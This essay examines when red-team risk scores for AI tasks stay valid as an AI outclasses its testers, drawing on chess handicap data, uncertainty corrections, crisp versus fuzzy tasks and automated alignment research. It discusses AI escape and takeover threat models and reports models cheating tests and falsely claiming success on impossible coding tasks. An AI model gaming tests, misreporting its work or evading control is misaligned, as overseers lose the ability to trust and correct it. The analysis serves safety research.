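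In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that a red team's success follows an S-shaped curve as the capability gap changes, dropping sharply once the AI under test is more capable than the tester. A company whose red team falls behind its AI may therefore record fewer successful attacks and mistake this for better safety.

### Why Elo is unsafe for rare events

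An assessor would struggle to measure a 1,600-point lead directly, because the weaker side would win only about one game in 10,000. It is more practical to add up smaller leads. If *A* leads *B* by 400 points, *B* leads *C* by 400, and so on, four steps add up to 1,600. Any error in the formula then builds up over those steps.

Chess has enough records to show such an error. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analysed 1.54 million rated games. Players with a 240-point lead should have scored 80 per cent but scored about 76 per cent, the expected score for a 200-point lead. Leads were worth about five-sixths of their nominal size throughout the data. If the same ratio held for a lead of 1,600 points, the weaker side's chance would be about 1 in 2,150 instead of 1 in 10,000.

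Even this large collection has little data on very unequal games. Only 53 games had a difference of exactly 700 points. Between 700 and 900 points, the stronger players typically scored 98 to 100 per cent. These percentages are too coarse to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

The direction of the error can also change. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* found that human underdogs do better than the Elo formula predicts and underdog chess programs do worse. A correction based on human games would therefore make predictions about programs less accurate. Nobody knows which pattern, if either, would fit an AI attacking a company's defences.

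Chess scores also count a draw as half a win, so an expected score of 1 per cent could mean two draws in 100 games and no wins. Some upsets have little to do with skill, and a company's defences might fail because an employee left a test account open. If that happens 1 time in 1,000, the risk can't fall to 1 in 10,000, however many points the defences are ahead. The 800-point figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly a score can go wrong.

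### Chess with missing pieces

Restricting an AI handicaps it, and people have measured in chess how much skill it takes to overcome a handicap. A strong program starts with one piece missing, which leaves it fewer options. Its human opponents' ratings show how good a player has to be to break even against it.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, describes losing only one of ten games against the program Stockfish, which started each game without its queen. This early test may overstate how much the handicap matters, because Stockfish doesn't set traps for a weaker player. It chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly.

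Developers then trained a version of another program, Leela, to play without its queen against imitations of strong human players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run these programs, estimated in March 2025 that a person needed a rating of about 2,550 in fast games on the website Lichess to break even against this version, according to a reader's comment under *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* titotal's rating in that format was 1,200.

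Special training made a similar difference when the program gave up only a knight. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best earlier result against grandmasters was the program Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. After training for the handicap, Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The score rose from 33 to 83 per cent, a gain of 400 points by the Elo formula, though some of that may reflect differences between the programs or the grandmasters. Still, assessors who had relied on the earlier matches would have greatly overestimated how much a missing knight protects the human player.

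Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, in slow games, a player needs a rating of about 2,600 to break even when Leela starts without a knight, and about 2,400 when it starts without a rook. The larger handicap therefore makes up for about 200 more points of human skill. Even with the extra rook, nobody won a game without playing at least 97 per cent accurately, by Lichess's measure.

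Giving the humans more time to think seems to lower Leela's rating by about 600 points, three times the difference between playing without a knight and playing without a rook. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in fast games against some of the world's top 50 players, but at 2,321 in 31 slow games against a weaker field. Leela played quickly in both.

An extra second per move can help the weaker player. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), titled players faced a program that had given up its queen in return for a knight. The program's performance rating was more than 100 points lower when the humans got an extra second per move on top of three minutes for the whole game, although practice explains some of the difference. With the extra second, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong outscored the program, by 20 points to 14.

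A company can't convert these figures into risk scores because, as one of titotal's readers objected, the advantage a person needs to beat Stockfish is almost no guide to a real confrontation with AI. A chess player sees every piece and knows every legal move, and the program has to wait its turn. An AI that writes server code might use a method nobody has listed and act a thousand times before anyone responds. Another reader argued that extra ability may help less in the real world than in chess, because so much of the real world is unpredictable. A far more intelligent forecaster, for example, might do no better than others at predicting the weather a year ahead.

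The history of the tests is more useful than the ratings. Everyone could see the rules, the handicap and the result of every game, yet people still misjudged the handicap until somebody trained a program to overcome it. The red team for a real task has to find the best way around a restriction under much worse conditions.

### Allowing for a red team that the AI outclasses

An assessor who can't measure the gap can still estimate the chance that it is too large. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to account for this kind of uncertainty in reports on very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A report's figure is the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose the figure is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.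 The overall risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

The same calculation works for a task risk score. Let *r* be the score, *q* the chance that the AI outclasses the red team, and *s* the risk if it does. Then

true risk = (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s*.

Careful experts make serious mistakes often enough for *q* to matter even without a capability gap. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release as much energy as 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. A safety analysis for the RHIC accelerator put one risk below 2 in a billion per year. The accelerator ran for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival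 so far. Any living observer would see that their planet had survived, however dangerous the universe was.

That analysis had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. They also cite an estimate that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. None of these figures accounts for an opponent who is looking for the flaw.

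### How the order of tasks reverses

Suppose the company has strengthened the defences around its server code, and that task now scores 1 in 100,000 based on the red team's results. Suppose also that the choice among 16 experiment designs now concerns the safety of a powerful later AI, and scores 1 in 1,000. By these scores, writing server code is a hundred times safer than choosing the design.

If the AI outclasses the red team, however, its code running on live machines might cause a catastrophe half the time, so *s* is 0.5. For the experiment choice, suppose each design would have at most a 1 in 1,600 chance of leading to catastrophe if somebody had fixed it in advance. By the bit-counting bound, even an AI that knows everything can raise this chance by a factor of at most 16, to 1 in 100, so *s* is 0.01.

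| Chance that the AI outclasses the red team (*q*) | Risk of server code | Risk of experiment choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 0.19% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.0% |

The order reverses where the two risks are equal, which is where

*q* / (1 − *q*) = (0.001 − 0.00001) / (0.5 − 0.01).

This gives a *q* of about 0.2 per cent. At that value, the risk of the server code is about 100 times its score, while the risk of the experiment choice has risen by only 2 per cent.

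A doubt of 0.2 per cent is very small for an argument about AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that an AI lacked the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95 per cent confidence in it required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, which they expected to be very hard to achieve. Reducing the doubt to 0.2 per cent would require about 99.97 per cent confidence in each. Several independent arguments for the same claim could make this easier.

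For an AI slightly better than its testers, *q* might be a few per cent. For a strongly superhuman AI, if the testers have no helpers of similar ability, *q* is close to 1, so the red team's score hardly matters and the ranking should depend on *s*.

The value of *s* depends on the AI's affordances and on how well people can check its output. A short list of permitted answers or a reliable way to check the output keeps *s* low however capable the AI is. A developer who expects the capability gap to grow should therefore sort tasks by *s* first, then use red-team scores to choose between tasks with a similar *s*.

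### The objection that *q* and *s* are guesses

The correction adds two numbers, *q* and *s*, that nobody can measure directly, and *Probing the Improbable* concedes that such quantities are very hard to estimate. But an assessor who leaves *q* out is in effect setting it to zero, which is also a guess and a much less plausible one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about risk management in general: when people can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough probabilities from experts.

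The ranking also holds if the guesses are fairly far off. If *s* for server code is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the order reverses when *q* is 1.1 per cent. If it is 0.02, the order reverses at 9 per cent. If *s* for the experiment choice is ten times higher than assumed, the order reverses at 0.25 per cent, almost the same as before. The reversal disappears only if *s* for server code is no higher than *s* for the experiment choice, and people can judge that comparison with more confidence than either number.

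An assessor could avoid estimating *s* by setting it to 1 for every task. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied this approach for software. In the notation used here, their limit on the risk is

*r* + *q* − *q* × *r*.

The limit can never be lower than the doubt *q*. To claim a risk of 1 in 1,000, for example, an expert would need to be 99.91 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The approach also makes it nearly impossible to rank tasks. With *q* at 10 per cent, the limit is 10.00 per cent for the server code and 10.09 per cent for the experiment choice. To separate the tasks, the assessor needs a reason to set *s* below 1 for some of them, which restrictions or checks on the output can provide.

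The limit falls quickly once the software has run without failure. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 2,000. The limit is about 1 in 95 before any tests and about 1 in 1,750 after 50 uses without a failure. This works only if the tests represent real use, and a worst-case assessor can't assume that they do, because the AI may be waiting for a better opportunity.

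The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the protection software of Sizewell B, a British reactor. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system that could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker claim for the software. A company could similarly rely less on a red team's score and more on a simple restriction, if the restriction would still hold when the score was wrong.

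An unreliable red-team score could also be too high, but a score of 1 in 100,000 can overstate the risk only slightly, while the true risk could be much higher. The correction therefore matters most for the lowest scores, which a developer would otherwise trust first.

Some tasks stay safe even after the correction. If the AI picks one of 16 colours for a website, *s* is tiny, so the task is safe even when *q* is 1.

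### Errors that tasks share

The same red team usually produces all of a company's scores, so an AI that outclasses the team on one task probably does so on others. The ranking of tasks would be unaffected if every score were five times too low, but being outclassed can cause errors of different sizes on different tasks. The calculation for the two tasks used the same *q* for both, and at 1 per cent the true risk was about 500 times the score for server code and 1.09 times the score for the experiment choice.

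Repetition affects the ranking more. Whether the AI outclasses the red team doesn't change from one use to the next, so that doubt applies once to the whole series of uses, while the ordinary risk *r* recurs with each use. Suppose the company assigns each task several times, and the uses are independent apart from this shared doubt.

| Times each task is assigned | Value of *q* at which the order reverses |
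|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 20% |

With 100 uses and a *q* of 10 per cent, the experiment choice is the more dangerous task, because its risk of 1 in 1,000 is taken 100 times. An assessor should therefore work out *r* and *s* for the whole planned series before ranking the tasks. For the experiment choice, this includes the possibility that several answers work together, which would raise *s* further. If *q* is close to 1, the server code is still the more dangerous task after 100 uses, but the margin is much smaller, at nearly 100 per cent against 63 per cent.

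Shared errors also make extra evidence less useful, as they do for safeguards that all rely on human knowledge. A second red team with the same training and tools may reduce *q* very little.

Physicists dealt with this problem when assessing whether black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. They first argued that any such black holes would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones without harm. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars long ago, yet those stars still exist. Ord and colleagues consider the three arguments much stronger together than any one alone, although all three could still fail if physicists had misunderstood something basic.

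An assessor could combine a red team's results with a short list of permitted outputs and a proof about the software that enforces the list. If the AI outclassed the red team, the assessor would still have the list and the proof.

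## Whether the tasks that can still be scored are worth doing

A short list of permitted outputs or a reliable checker can keep a score valid however much more capable the AI is than its testers, but both limit what the AI can do. An AI that only picks colours for a website, for example, is safe but nearly useless. Critics suspect that most tasks with dependable scores are like this, and that the work people want from a strongly superhuman AI requires long, open-ended answers that no such list or checker can handle. If so, developers would have little reason to use such an AI even if its scores were accurate.

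### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike divided tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that a crisp task has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Reasonable experts may disagree about fuzzy tasks, which have no such criteria. Leike's examples in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, included deciding which of two AI answers is less offensive and whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions.

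Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though it is hard to write exact rules for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

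Other tasks are hard to check only because checking takes a lot of time or money. A drug trial, for example, may take years but can have a clear result. A commenter on the forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* predicts that AI will take over such tasks much sooner than other hard-to-check work.

Most real tasks have a crisp part and a fuzzy part.

| Task | What people can check | What needs judgement |
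|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Verifying software | Whether the program meets its specification | Whether the specification covers everything important |
| Choosing an experiment | Whether the answer is on the list | Whether it is a good choice |
| Alignment research | Code, measurements and test scores | What the results imply about a more capable AI |
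| Policy advice | Facts and arithmetic | Forecasts, values and how people will react |

Policy advice is the hardest of these to make safe. Carlsmith includes political debate, philosophy and predictions about the future among the subjects on which people have a weak record of reaching agreement. The advice is also free text for powerful readers, so a hostile AI could use it to manipulate them. A government could ask for only a "yes" or "no" to reduce this risk, but few ministers would act on an answer without reasons.

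A fuzzy task can still have a valid score. The choice among 16 experiment designs is fuzzy, but the short list limits the harm. It also limits the benefit, though by less. If the value of the designs follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is typically about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. The longer list less than doubles the gain, while the bound on the risk rises 64-fold. A long list is worth more if a few designs are far better than all the others, as may happen in research.

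These gains depend on the AI choosing well, and people have trouble telling whether it has. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' only 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussions, when only strong preferences were counted.

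Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had clearly preferred one of the two. They estimate that experts would pick the preferred proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, and no other model released up to summer 2026 did clearly better than chance. This suggests that AI systems had poor research judgement then. But the test measures agreement with people, so an AI with much better judgement than any human might also score badly. If a strongly superhuman AI made a surprising choice, researchers would have trouble telling whether it was brilliant or harmful.

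### The case that much useful work is checkable

Crisp tasks can matter a great deal. AI can already do some of them at low cost, including the machine-checked proofs and verified software libraries of 2026. Carlsmith suggests that if AI could formally verify enough of the world's code, it could radically improve security everywhere. A strongly superhuman AI that only wrote proofs that code is correct would make it harder for other AI systems to escape their restrictions or take over computers.

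Science offers a larger supply of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a measurement. In normal science, they test ideas against experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual work, they can do little except think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science, and expects AI that does this well to help with the conceptual work too, for example by running many experiments on oversight methods.

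AI has already done well on an alignment problem with a numerical score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

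But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. In a later, more encouraging study by Anthropic, agents worked on ten well-understood alignment failures. Their best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

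Leike gives another reason for hope in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), where he writes that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time at Anthropic. If they took 5 per cent, and AI did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times faster. He also suggests ways around an AI's poor taste, such as letting it try many ideas, keeping the interesting results and repeating those experiments several times.

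All this supports using AI for alignment research, but only partly supports low worst-case scores. A good test result is much weaker evidence than an accepted proof, because a training method can score well on a test and also make the model dangerous in situations the test doesn't cover. A hostile AI could look for such a method. Even after a good result, an assessor still has to decide what else the method might do.

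### The judgement at the end of safety research

Safety researchers eventually have to decide whether the next AI is safe enough to use, which is a fuzzy question. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI could help people reach a confident but badly wrong answer even if it isn't trying to deceive them.

Nobody can safely give a new AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately made misaligned, and then judge how much the results reveal about the new AI. In most sciences, later experiments correct bad judgements, but here a company might use a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake.

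Researchers also have to combine many results that may share a flaw. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a new AI isn't secretly working against its developers, and each paper would have a 1 in 2 chance of supporting the claim if it were false. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten would support a false claim is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that this theory is mistaken in a way that makes every paper reassuring. That chance is then about 1 in 10, even though each paper is as reliable as before. AI systems that share training data and methods could make such shared errors more likely.

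Breaking the question into checkable parts has limits, because experts could also disagree about a part, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true. Existing methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may share errors.

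Even work that looks crisp can involve judgement calls. An AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to present the results. It may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that saves a test for hidden misalignment in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

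AI systems also seem to behave worse when people can't easily check their work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reports more problems on large and difficult tasks than he would expect in ordinary programming. Bowkis and colleagues report that when developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Both results suggest that people should be careful about accepting hard-to-check work on trust, though neither shows that an AI wants a catastrophe.

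### More output than people can read

If AI takes over research on a large scale, reviewers will also be unable to read most of what it produces. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) considers 10,000 AI agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A token is a short piece of text, which Lermen treats as roughly one word. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, or about one token in 10,000.

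Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million to one by September 2030 if the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power and that power doubles every seven months. The projection leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would raise the ratio further.

Automatic checking reduces the load, but if programs checked 99 per cent of the agents' output, the rest would still be about 100 times more than the thousand people could read. They could keep up only if programs checked 99.99 per cent. In practice people don't need to read every token, because much of the output would be rough work or repeated attempts. They could read summaries instead, but they would have to trust whatever chose what to leave out. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking after the first few summaries turn out to be right.

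Preferring checkable tasks could also speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Lermen points out that capability research has clearer measures of success. On one test of programming ability, the best models' scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to more than 85 per cent by early 2026. A company that gave its AI every task with a low risk score might therefore produce a stronger AI much faster than it learned to make one safe. Even if every risk score were correct, the tasks together could widen the capability gap between the AI and its testers, which makes later scores unreliable.

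### Using weaker AI for the fuzzy work

Developers can give fuzzy work to weaker AIs instead of their strongest one. Carlsmith recommends delegating parts of a task to weaker and more trusted systems wherever possible, and calls the use of weaker but still very helpful AI "one of humanity's most promising paths forward". Such systems might be about as capable as humans, and their strategies for causing harm would be more limited. If people could recognise all of those strategies, ones beyond human understanding would no longer be a problem, though checks could still be too scarce or too slow.

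Worst-case scores also work best on earlier systems, because a red team can plausibly match their abilities. Carlsmith likewise considers restrictions most promising for these systems, and thinks developers will probably need a mature science of shaping an AI's motives as well by the time they build a superintelligence.

Weaker AI may be enough to do alignment research. Leike argues that developers need only an AI that is as good as they are at this research and that they trust to do it well, so they don't need to align a superintelligence directly. People could still understand the AI's work, because it would be in their own field. Human researchers might not be able to judge superhuman alignment research, though, just as Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, even with the job split into small pieces and AI systems debating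 the answers.

### Whether the window lasts

The plan depends on what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", a period when AI can help a great deal but can't take over. That period might never come, because AI might become able to take over before it becomes very helpful. If it does come, progress might be so fast that it ends before anyone benefits, or developers might fail to get the useful work out of the AI.

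By Lermen's estimates, available computing power doubles every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. Together they double effective computing power about every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7). If the window covered a tenfold increase in effective computing power, it would last about a year, or about four months if automated research tripled the pace. Nobody knows how wide the window is, and slow experiments or shortages of data and chips could hold progress back.

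A company can keep using an older AI after competitors release stronger ones, and their release doesn't invalidate the older AI's risk scores. But a competitor's AI may cause the catastrophe that the company was trying to prevent. The company may also lose customers, and with them the money for safety research.

Carlsmith suggests that if developers can pause only for a limited time, they should do so inside the window, when AI can make the extra time more productive. Carlsmith concedes that companies planning to race until the last safe moment might stop too late or not at all. Earlier restraint could also make later restraint easier by giving companies and governments practice. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is very worried that the least cautious developers will push ahead too early, and thinks laws and norms will have to help. Better defences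 could lengthen the window, since an AI that could take over a poorly protected world might fail against a well-protected one.

### An AI can be weak and dangerous

Calling an AI "weaker" is also misleading when its abilities are very uneven. Carlsmith accepts that a system short of superintelligence might still find strategies people can't detect, because it would probably be superhuman at some things and ordinary at others. In the same year that AI proved famous theorems, the best model in *TASTE* was only slightly better than chance at judging research proposals.

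The unevenness may follow a pattern, since *Benchmarking real work* notes that models tend to be much better at tasks where they can check their own success. Breaking into a computer is such a task because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but judging what an experiment implies about a future AI is not. AI could therefore become superhuman at hacking well before it can do the fuzzy research that safety needs, and there might never be a useful window for that research.

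An AI may also learn subtler harm, such as quietly misleading a research team, more slowly than hacking, because that harm has no clear test of success either. If so, an assessor might give the AI fuzzy research work on a computer with no network connection and few tools, where its hacking skill would be much less useful.

### Measuring how much work is checkable

The two sides mostly disagree about how much of a research programme can be turned into checkable parts without losing its value, which researchers could measure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes, code and meeting records from finished projects that were not in their training data, and comparing how well the agents and people continue the work. Researchers could adapt this test by having one team use AI only through proofs, short menus and automatic measurements, while another uses it freely. The comparison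 would show how many of the original findings the restricted team still reached, and how much longer it took.

The findings would need to be weighted by importance. If the restricted team reached 90 of the 100 findings but missed the ten that determined whether a model was safe to release, the pessimists would have the better case. Counting hours could mislead in the same way, because researchers may spend only 5 per cent of their time on matters of taste, such as which question to study, but a bad choice can waste the rest.

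Another proposed experiment tests how well reviewers, helped by other AI systems, can find errors that an AI has hidden in a collection of research papers. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tasks that experts can judge but beginners can't. Experts supply the right answers, and researchers measure how much various methods help the beginners. If the beginners did nearly as well as the experts with this help, people would have more reason to think they could supervise an AI somewhat more capable than they are. The result would be less informative about a strongly superhuman AI, since no expert could supply the answers.

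Researchers can also test whether good performance carries over from easy problems to hard ones. In Carlsmith's example, they train an AI on physics problems at the first level of difficulty and test it on the second, to estimate how it would do on a third level that nobody can mark. The method doesn't work on an AI that is deliberately misleading its testers, so a worst-case assessor couldn't rely on it. It could still show whether honest AI is good at fuzzy work, which Leike's team had made little progress on despite working on it for much of a year.
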